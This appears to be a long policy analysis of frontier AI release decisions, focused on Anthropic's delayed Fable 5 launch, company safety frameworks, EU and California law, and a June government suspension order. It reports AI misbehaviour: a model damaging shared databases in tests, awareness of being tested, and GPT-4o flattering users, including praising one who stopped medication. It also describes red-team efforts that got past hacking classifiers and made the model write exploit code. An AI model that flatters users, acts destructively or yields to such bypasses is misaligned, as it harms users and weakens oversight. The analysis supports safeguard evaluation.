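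Anthropic had in effect answered the charge of neglect three weeks earlier, when it published a full risk assessment of a model it was withholding. This was the first time it had published a system card for a model without making that model generally available. Anthropic also disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and said that they reflected "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported on both the model's awareness of tests and the admitted errors.

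The critique is stronger against the public debate than against the company, because the company had studied misalignment at length. But the April assessment left out use by the public, so publishing it could not show that misalignment would be acceptable after a general release. The critique therefore applies to premise 1, and better defenses against hackers do not address it.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili noted that the most worrying behavior had appeared during monitored use inside Anthropic, after a 24-hour review, and concluded that testing before deployment cannot be the main safeguard. They favored staged deployment, live monitoring, procedures for handling incidents and repeated decisions about whether to continue. They did not conclude that Anthropic should withhold such models.

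They also worried that unauthorized users might get hold of the model and cause a failure, by accident or on purpose. According to *The Day After Mythos*, a June commentary on the Fable 5 release, a private group on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview in early April by guessing where to send requests, so Anthropic did not fully control who used the model even during the restricted stage.

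### Computing shortage or publicity

All of this assumes that Anthropic's stated reason for the delay was the real one. Two other explanations circulated, and either would change what outsiders can infer from the later release.

One suspicion was that Anthropic limited the release because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Fortune (2026) reported in April that the company had suffered outages and capped usage at peak hours while it limited the rollout of Mythos, a larger and more expensive model. Lee (2026), in *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, wrote that this suspicion was growing, although Anthropic said its motive was purely safety. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits* reports that US officials believed Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors, but also that the White House had rejected Anthropic's plan to give about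 70 more companies access. Anthropic was evidently willing to serve more customers than it had, though adding 70 companies is a much smaller step than a public release.

The June launch shows capacity really was tight. Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only two weeks and said subscribers would then have to pay for their usage until it had enough capacity. Anthropic was open about this limit, which suggests it did not need to cite safety as a reason to ration a popular model. The successor was probably also cheaper to run than Mythos Preview, judging by its lower price.

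If a shortage of computing power caused the delay, a cheaper model and more computing power would be enough to explain the release. The release would then not be evidence that Anthropic thought it had solved the hacking problem, and the case for premise 2 would depend entirely on tests of the safeguards.

The other explanation was publicity. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* sympathized with cynics who see "scare-mongering for the sake of marketing", and pointed to the short time between Anthropic's warning and the release. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ agreed that the caution could be good public relations but found plenty of substance behind it. Willison thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic said that by June its partners had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious software flaws. That figure is the company's own, but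 the UK AI Security Institute's tests also point to a real danger.

If Anthropic did exaggerate the hazard, premise 2 becomes easier to accept. But the other premises become harder to accept, because the evidence that the remaining risks are low comes largely from the same company. A reader commenting under *The Day After Mythos* argues that once a safety restriction also protects a company's competitive position, outsiders can no longer tell which purpose it serves, even if the company is sincere.

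Safety, capacity and publicity could all have been reasons for limiting the release. In April, the hacking risk and a shortage of computing power might each have been enough to prevent a general release. If so, solving only one of these problems would not have allowed it.

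## Which risks can block a release under company policies and law

Premise 1 requires that a company has judged every other risk acceptable for general release. A company is most likely to have made that judgment where a rule required it, and the rules cover only a few kinds of harm. Under the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, a model's skill with viruses can trigger special checks before release, but the way it talks to a suicidal teenager or a tendency to delete files without permission does not.

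The policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Each company wrote its own and can change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most dangerous levels the framework describes. The main example is GPT-6 Astra's "Critical" rating for hacking.

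### What the policies cover

All three companies use capability thresholds. The table shows which risks have a threshold in each policy.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes, along with nuclear and radiological weapons |
| Hacking | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Misalignment | Yes, for sabotage that could lead to a global catastrophe | No separate threshold | Yes, for models that might undermine human control |
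| Large-scale manipulation | No | No | Yes, on an exploratory basis |
| Harm to distressed users | No | No | No |

Even when a policy or law lets a risk block a release, it usually covers only extreme cases. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic is concerned with dangers such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Mythos 5 damaged shared databases in tests, which was misalignment in the ordinary sense but fell far short of either standard.

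OpenAI is the most explicit about how it chooses which risks to track. The harm must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last condition excludes many harms. For example, a harm that builds up over months of conversation, and that OpenAI could still correct, would not qualify even if many people suffered.

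OpenAI deals with misalignment indirectly. Once a model has a dangerous level of ability in a tracked area, such as hacking, the company must also report on its safeguards against the model causing that harm by itself. This makes sense for catastrophes, since a misaligned model can't cause one without dangerous abilities, but the requirement doesn't cover a model that is merely careless with its users' property.

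The companies also work on harms that their thresholds omit. Anthropic points to its usage policy and its research on social effects, Google to its AI Principles, and OpenAI to its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. These efforts may well influence a release, but the three policies that set the thresholds do not make a release depend on them.

### OpenAI and Google require safeguards first

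OpenAI has two levels in each tracked area, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company may not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

This policy can therefore forbid a release, although OpenAI judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends a course of action. The chief executive or a designee then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also act without the group, which cannot block a decision by delaying it. A board committee can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

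OpenAI also allows itself an exception when a competitor is less careful. Fortune (2025) reported that the company might now release a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". OpenAI must first confirm that a rival has released such a model without comparable safeguards. It may then relax its own safeguards only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Even with these conditions, a risk that blocks a release could stop blocking it after a rival's release, although OpenAI's model has not changed.

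Google's policy similarly requires an internal body to judge the residual risk acceptable before the company releases a model that crosses a threshold. For the higher of Google's two kinds of threshold, that body also needs a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use. The body may consider how many people will have access, how often anyone has attempted the misuse in question, and whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker protection.

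Google considers a model acceptable for release if it reaches none of the thresholds. That rule is sensible for weapons and large cyberattacks, but it doesn't cover the ordinary harms that Google leaves to other programs. A review of the policy, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomed the lower thresholds that Google added in April. It also called the governance section thin and criticized Google for relying on internal judgment with limited outside accountability. Google does not name the person or committee that makes the final decision.

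### Anthropic requires an assessment

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, replaced most of that stricter commitment.

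For each threshold, Anthropic now lists the measures it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, and a more ambitious set it recommends for the whole industry. Under the industry recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that its models will not lead to catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations "unilaterally".

Anthropic's own plan is firmest on known chemical and biological weapons. The company promises to keep its classifiers, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now, so releasing a model without such protections would break the policy. On misalignment, it plans mainly to describe its monitoring, the model's abilities and tendencies, and the overall level of risk.

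Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. In a Risk Report, the company's policy requires it to estimate the risk that remains from each threat and overall, and to explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on other companies' models posing similar risks, the report also needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board's members. Any of them could refuse, but the policy doesn't set a level of risk at which they must.

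Anthropic's firm commitments to delay a release are in an appendix about competitors. Anthropic will delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor with a comparable model can make such an argument and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. Both commitments apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or that come with a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. In April, Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the company's threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

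### Why the policy did not hold back Mythos Preview

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for hacking, and Anthropic had concluded that catastrophic risk was low in the areas the policy does cover. The company could therefore write, in the footnote to Mythos Preview's system card, that its decision to withhold the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements".

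Anthropic was using its own discretion. In an update to the policy five days before it announced the model, Anthropic (2026) had stated that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even where the policy did not require it. It described this as clarifying what had always been true.

OpenAI's rules would probably have led to the same result, but they would have required it. A model reaches the High level for hacking if it automates finding and exploiting flaws that matter in practice. Mythos Preview could do this, so OpenAI would have needed strong safeguards before a general release. It might even have had to consider whether the model had reached the Critical level.

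The footnote shows that Anthropic was more cautious in April than its policy required, and that the policy settled little in advance. A company that withholds a model voluntarily can also end the delay when it chooses, and outsiders have no written rule to check that decision against.

Anthropic also redefined its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons on May 26, two weeks before it released Fable 5, "to better track the threat model of concern". It then concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, the judgment Mowshowitz disputed. The timing looks bad, but it does not show that Anthropic changed the definition so that the model would pass. If a model does cross the threshold, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to work with policymakers on detecting such threats. It had already extended its biology classifiers for Fable 5,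 so a different rating might not have changed the release much.

### Fixed thresholds or an overall judgment

Some critics think Anthropic wrote version 3 of its policy so that it would not hinder releases. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told TIME in February that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect. Without a threshold to trigger action, the danger may grow a little with each model, with no obvious moment to stop.

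Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for.

Its other defense is that yes-or-no thresholds had become hard to apply. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was increasingly difficult to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It therefore also published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage its work. Such a report gives readers much more information than a yes-or-no decision.

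Fixed rules had also caused smaller problems. An early version of the policy required a full round of tests every three months, and Anthropic found that this pushed its teams to put the frequency of testing ahead of its quality. An overall assessment also fits premise 4 better, because separate thresholds cannot show how risks add up.

These are good arguments about how to measure risk, but they aren't reasons for the policy to set no limit on it. Anthropic could assess the overall risk of each model and also promise not to release one above a certain level. It cites competition as its reason for not making that promise, which holds only if a pause by Anthropic would leave the field to less careful developers. That reason is fairly weak for Fable 5 because, by Anthropic's own account, it knew of no other developer that had a model of this kind ready for general release with adequate safeguards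 a week before the launch.

### GPT-4o and harms below every threshold

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that none of these thresholds would have stopped. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In one exchange that spread online, it praised a user who had stopped taking medication. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

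OpenAI published a detailed account on May 2. The update had done well on its standard tests. In A/B tests, in which different users get different versions of a product, the small group who tried the new version seemed to like it. But some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had only their impressions to weigh against the favorable results. It released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

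The numbers were less reassuring than they looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers, and it concluded that this had weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. People often like being agreed with, so if training had made the model more agreeable, the fault could easily have looked like an improvement in a test of whether users liked the model.

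OpenAI hosted the model, so it could change the system prompt on April 27 and begin restoring the previous version the next day.

Ten days before the update, OpenAI had published the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which removed persuasion from the risks it tracks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through other policies and keep studying its models' effects on emotional well-being. Keeping persuasion on the list would probably have made no difference, because that category concerned a model's power to change people's beliefs, and a flattering model mostly reinforces the beliefs they already have.

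### Did OpenAI keep its promise to block launches?

In its May 2 account, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them precisely or A/B tests looked good. In effect, testers' doubts could block a future launch.

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the rate of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to draw out flattery had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to less than 6%. That October, it said it would add emotional reliance on the model and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for new models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, includes alignment tests when a model is deployed internally and protection against both misuse and misalignment once it is public.

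It is much harder to tell whether OpenAI has blocked any releases. There is no well-known case in which it delayed a model because of the model's personality or effect on users, but a company can postpone a launch without telling anyone. OpenAI made the promise after the second version of its Preparedness Framework came out, so the framework does not include it. OpenAI could add the promise in the rewrite it announced in August 2026.

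The promise covered new launches but not models already in use. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. The restored version didn't include the faulty update, but by OpenAI's own measure it was still more sycophantic than GPT-5. OpenAI kept it in ChatGPT until February 2026.

### The European Union requires a judgment before release

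European rules come closest to requiring what premise 1 assumes. The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

A signatory must identify its model's systemic risks, which are roughly those large enough to affect the European public or economy as a whole. It must define in advance what would make each risk acceptable. It may then put the model on the market only if it judges each risk, and the overall risk, to be acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. Because signatories must judge the overall risk, the code also addresses part of premise 4.

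The code always treats four risks as systemic: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. It therefore requires Anthropic to assess the risk of cyberattacks before a release in Europe, even though the company's own policy has no threshold for them. Anthropic had outside groups test Mythos Preview in the same four areas. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework that covers all four, partly to explain how the company meets the code.

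Signatories also have to look for other systemic risks, and the code lists risks to public mental health as an example. A model that flatters hundreds of millions of people might pose such a risk. But the developer decides whether it does, and also sets its own standard for how much risk is acceptable. A company with a lenient standard could comply with the code and still release a model that most outsiders would consider too risky.

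The European Commission can challenge such a judgment. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers took effect on August 2, 2026, so when Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it had duties under the Act, but the Commission could not yet penalize it for failing to meet them.

### California requires publication

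California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. It sets no level of risk above which a company must withhold a model. Some bills before Congress would let the federal government block dangerous models.

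SB 53 can make a company's own promises binding because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a framework rules out releasing a model without certain safeguards, releasing one without them would break the law. If it requires only an assessment, the company can release the model after completing the assessment.

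This gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic handles its SB 53 duties in a separate compliance document, so California may not be able to enforce a commitment that appears only in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

The law's definition of catastrophe is broader than OpenAI's in one respect, since it has a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. But the harm must come from a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by an AI without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's or user's control. Harm from a sycophantic chatbot would be spread over many separate conversations, so a developer could comply with SB 53 without assessing that harm.

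## How to tell whether the original hazard has been fixed

Company policies and laws mostly leave the developer to judge whether its own safeguards are good enough. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that its new safeguards against hacking were good enough and released Fable 5. Three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign users, because researchers at Amazon had reportedly got past those safeguards. The dispute that followed was about premise 2, that the hazard behind the delay is now acceptably low. The two sides disagreed about both the facts and what would count as a fix.

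### How Fable 5 handles a hacking request

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests, but it also relies heavily on classifiers, which work in two stages according to Anthropic.

A detector called a probe first checks all traffic by reading the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. If the probe flags a conversation, a separate AI model trained to recognize hacking decides whether to block it, taking the probe's result into account. Anthropic trained these classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks that its automated attackers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which a model works by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

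When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5 in Anthropic's apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect to the model directly get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on the same fallback. In one set of hacking tests, where nobody tried to evade the safeguards, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Because the classifiers flagged attempts so consistently, Fable 5 did about as well on hacking tasks as Opus 4.8, and Anthropic concluded that it gave users no more help with hacking than the older model.

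Hacking is hard to block without also blocking legitimate security work, because attackers and defenders do many of the same things. A consultant whom a bank pays to break into its network needs the same skills as a criminal hacker. In a post after the June dispute, Anthropic said Fable 5 should always block work that mostly helps attackers, such as writing ransomware. It should also block some routine security work, such as writing code that exploits a flaw, until Anthropic has better ways to limit that work to people it trusts. Anthropic wants to allow ordinary debugging and many lower-risk tasks, such as finding flaws that other models can already find.

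The classifiers also block much of this lower-risk work, because Anthropic deliberately set them to stop many requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch. A wide margin makes the classifiers more likely to catch a disguised attack. A user who gets past them may also get only harmless requests answered, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. Because of the margin, honest users get a weaker model for some ordinary work. At launch, Anthropic said that less than 5% of sessions had any fallback, for hacking or anything else.

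The safeguards do not remove the hacking ability, which Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5. This kind of fix can fail after release even if nobody changes the model or the safeguards, because someone may find a new way around them.

### What testers achieved before launch

Anthropic had several groups attack the safeguards, using tasks such as developing ransomware or exploiting a known flaw. It chose tasks that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards and not a lack of skill.

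| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks that each worked on one simple task |
| Private bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5's launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer attacks |
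| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak to the launch version | One Firefox flaw exploited and several simpler tasks completed; no universal jailbreak |

The public bounty, which paid people for successful jailbreaks, is weaker evidence than the number of attempts suggests. Anthropic believes the attempts took on the order of 1,000 hours in total, or about 36 seconds each, so many were probably quick variations on one another. Participants also attacked Opus 4.8 rather than Fable 5. The two models had the same second-stage classifier but different probes, because a probe works only on the model it was trained for. Anthropic did not give participants the access needed for highly automated attacks.

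The private bounty targeted Fable 5, and nobody succeeded. But the program was brief, and Anthropic's vetting of participants reduced the number of attempts.

The clearest comparison between models comes from Anthropic's automated attacker, a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic used it to try to get other models to complete short hacking tasks. It succeeded on 73% of tasks against Opus 4.7, 57% against Opus 4.8 and 5% against Fable 5, so the new safeguards stopped most of the attacks that worked on models Anthropic was already selling. Anthropic did not consider the remaining 5% a significant weakness, since some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses. However, an attacker built on Opus 4.7 is probably less inventive than the best human testers.

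The UK AI Security Institute's testers got further. Within a few hours, they got the model to answer single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably get it through a complete long attack, and they were still trying when Anthropic released Fable 5.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a paper from the US security think tank CNAS, reports that the institute had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The institute warned against such comparisons between models, although this one seems to favor Fable 5. It had little time with Fable 5 and spent much of its effort adapting its methods to long tasks.

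Another outside partner, which Anthropic did not name, tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. But the institute got answers to such requests within hours, so the safeguards were evidently much better at stopping known techniques than new ones.

These results are good evidence that breaking the safeguards takes skill and that serious jailbreaks take days of work. They don't show that nobody can do it, and Anthropic never said they did. It expected the classifiers to hold for several days against continuous attack by top experts. It aimed to make jailbreaks slow and difficult enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them at scale. Still, hacking was the danger that had justified the delay, and the institute's testers were making progress. Anthropic could have waited a few weeks to learn how far they would get.

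### The order of June 12

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Soon after the launch, Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and called Anthropic on Friday, June 12.

At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 without a license, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

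*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware reported him as saying that the administration issued the order "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, and that it wanted to lift the order once Anthropic had patched the jailbreak.

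Other officials gave different reasons and conditions. One told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. A patch to Fable 5 would not meet that condition. Lutnick's letter, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the most serious claim, that Amazon and five other companies had opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5.

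Anthropic disputed most of this. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had seen a demonstration in which the model found a few minor, already known flaws. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials first asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, without giving details, and that the company never refused to fix anything. Another person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release after helping to test the model. The two sides also disagreed about how hard it had been to reach Anthropic's executives by phone.

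Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that every developer's safeguards have narrow weaknesses and that recalling a model over one of them would, if applied as a rule, halt essentially all new releases. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process.

Rozenshtein, a law professor, found the legal authority for the order plausible. But the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and it was far from clear that using a model on a company's own servers counts as an export. He wrote that to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were insufficient, which was the point in dispute.

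### Could weaker models do the same?

Anthropic's main defense was that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws Fable 5 found for Amazon. All eight models it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

Outsiders gave this some support. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that, according to people familiar with Amazon's concerns, those concerns centered on "proofs of concept", code that shows a flaw is real and that security teams often use to understand and repair it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read a copy of Amazon's findings and saw defensive work, not mass exploitation. Fortune (2026) reported that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Anthropic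 had approached her about the matter, so she was not fully independent. But more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's comparison showed that weaker models could match what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-level models apart. But the published comparison covers only the findings in the report. Someone else could have tried the same bypass on harder targets, where Fable 5's extra ability might have mattered.

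Anthropic's account also changed somewhat. On June 12 it mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws, and on June 30 it acknowledged the exploit code as well. Its own list includes exploit development as high-risk work that Fable 5 should block. The code poses little danger because eight other models can write it, but the safeguards had still failed at something they were meant to do.

The government's case looks weaker. In these press accounts, officials gave no technical details to support the claim that testers had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Researchers at the Commerce Department's own Center for AI Standards and Innovation later tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong".

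On June 26 the government let a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again, and Lutnick wrote that the talks had made "significant progress". The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days users were complaining that coding tasks and basic biology questions were being blocked.

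Adding the new classifier ended the dispute but did not establish who had been right. If Anthropic was right, the classifier made Fable 5 less useful in order to block something that attackers could get elsewhere. But if the model's full abilities had been exposed, as the officials claimed, a classifier aimed at one technique fixed very little of the problem.

### Measuring how bad a jailbreak is

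The trouble in June arose partly because developers and governments had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale based on four measures.

| Measure | Question | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | It speeds up even experts |
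| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One technique works on many targets |
| Ease of weaponization | How much work does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker learn the technique? | It is already public |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (information only) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. For the worst cases, such as a jailbreak that criminals are already using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it has confirmed the severity.

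Capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak that scores zero on it scores zero overall. If weaker models really could do everything in Amazon's report, the bypass would score zero, no matter how easy Moussouris found it. The score can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects it.

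CNAS proposed a similar scale that adds a measure it calls depth, which distinguishes a jailbreak that gets a single answer from one that keeps a model working through a long attack. The distinction mattered in the UK AI Security Institute's tests, where testers got single answers within hours but days later had still not reliably obtained a complete attack.

CNAS also wanted government agencies to reproduce and score each reported jailbreak, then choose a proportionate response, such as a patch, identity checks for users or, at the extreme, an end to public access. A severity scale is less useful if only the developer applies it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave describes the experience of FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for many developers before release. Developers listen to its findings but dispute how severe the problems are and decide by themselves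 when to update their safeguards.

### What "fixed" can mean

"Fixed" could mean that misuse has become impossible. Nobody claims this for Fable 5, and Anthropic thinks no developer can currently achieve it. Testing couldn't establish it either, because failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. If this were the standard for premise 2, the June order would have been justified, but so would an order against every other capable model.

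"Fixed" can also mean that misuse is slow and difficult enough for the developer to catch it in time, which was Anthropic's aim. The launch tests support the claim that the safeguards are hard to break, but they didn't measure how quickly Anthropic would notice a criminal who had broken them. Needing five days of expert work would stop most petty criminals, but the military intelligence services that worried Lutnick could easily do that much. And if the first attacker publishes the technique, others can use it without repeating the work.

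A third possibility is that the release leaves attackers no better off than they already are with other models, so its marginal risk is close to zero. Anthropic relied on this claim when it compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8, and again when it answered Amazon's report. It is the easiest claim to check, since testers can give several models the same task. But the comparison becomes more lenient whenever someone releases a stronger model, so a hazard can count as fixed even if nobody has improved the safeguards. OpenAI similarly became willing to publish GPT-2 once others had built similar models. The standard also depends on the developer's own products. Opus 4.8, Anthropic's baseline for Fable 5, had safeguards that let Anthropic's automated attacker complete 57% of the test tasks.

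On the evidence available by July, Fable 5 probably gave an ordinary user no more help with hacking than existing models did. Misuse probably also required enough resources to deter most attempts by criminals of modest means. The evidence is much more limited for a state willing to spend weeks on a jailbreak and keep it secret.

### How the safeguards changed after July

Anthropic has since relaxed some of these safeguards, so a judgment about the June version doesn't automatically apply to later ones.

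Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with a broad block on biology requests because a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August, the company cut biology blocks by about 85% by rewriting the rules the classifier learns from, asking experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retraining the classifier. Fable 5 could then explain a blood test or discuss symptoms. Requests the classifier still blocked went to Opus 5, a newer model that Anthropic considers less capable in biology.

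Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on dangerous requests, but its announcement didn't say how many it missed. Outsiders need both that number and the number of false alarms. A developer can always reduce false alarms by making a classifier less strict, but this also lets more dangerous requests through. Retraining can reduce both kinds of error, but the 85% figure alone doesn't show whether it did.

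The hacking safeguards changed in September with version 5.1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone could now use the model to look for software flaws, but requests to write exploits still went to a weaker model. Partly as a result, users of Anthropic's coding tool could expect about 60% fewer interruptions from these safeguards. The public could now ask the model to find flaws without a bypass, less than three months after the government had shut down its predecessor, Fable 5, over a bypass that made it do so. Anthropic argues that defenders gain more than attackers when people find flaws and report them responsibly, a view many security experts have long held.

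Fable 5.1 was also better at hacking than Fable 5, and Anthropic reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for it. That is reassuring, but it differs from Anthropic's claim at launch that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The draft severity scale has a High level just below Critical, so the new claim could be true even if people had found quite serious jailbreaks.

Anthropic also loosened its monitoring in September, when it exempted eligible business customers from the 30-day storage of their traffic until a new system was ready. Under that system, customers will store the data themselves and normally do any human review. Anthropic expects it to prevent misuse just as well, but until it is in place, the company is less likely to catch a slow attack through one of those customers' accounts.

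## What wider access does to the risks that were not fixed

Even a complete fix for Fable 5's hacking ability would have left its other flaws in place, and the general release exposed far more people to them. Premise 3 is that neither the fix nor the wider access raises any other risk above its acceptable level. To check this, a company has to estimate how many people will encounter each remaining flaw and whether the new safeguards reduce or worsen it.

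### How a flaw grows with its audience

Expected harm is the number of times people get into a situation where the model can fail, multiplied by how often it fails there and by how bad each failure is. If the model stays the same, the number of failures grows with the audience.

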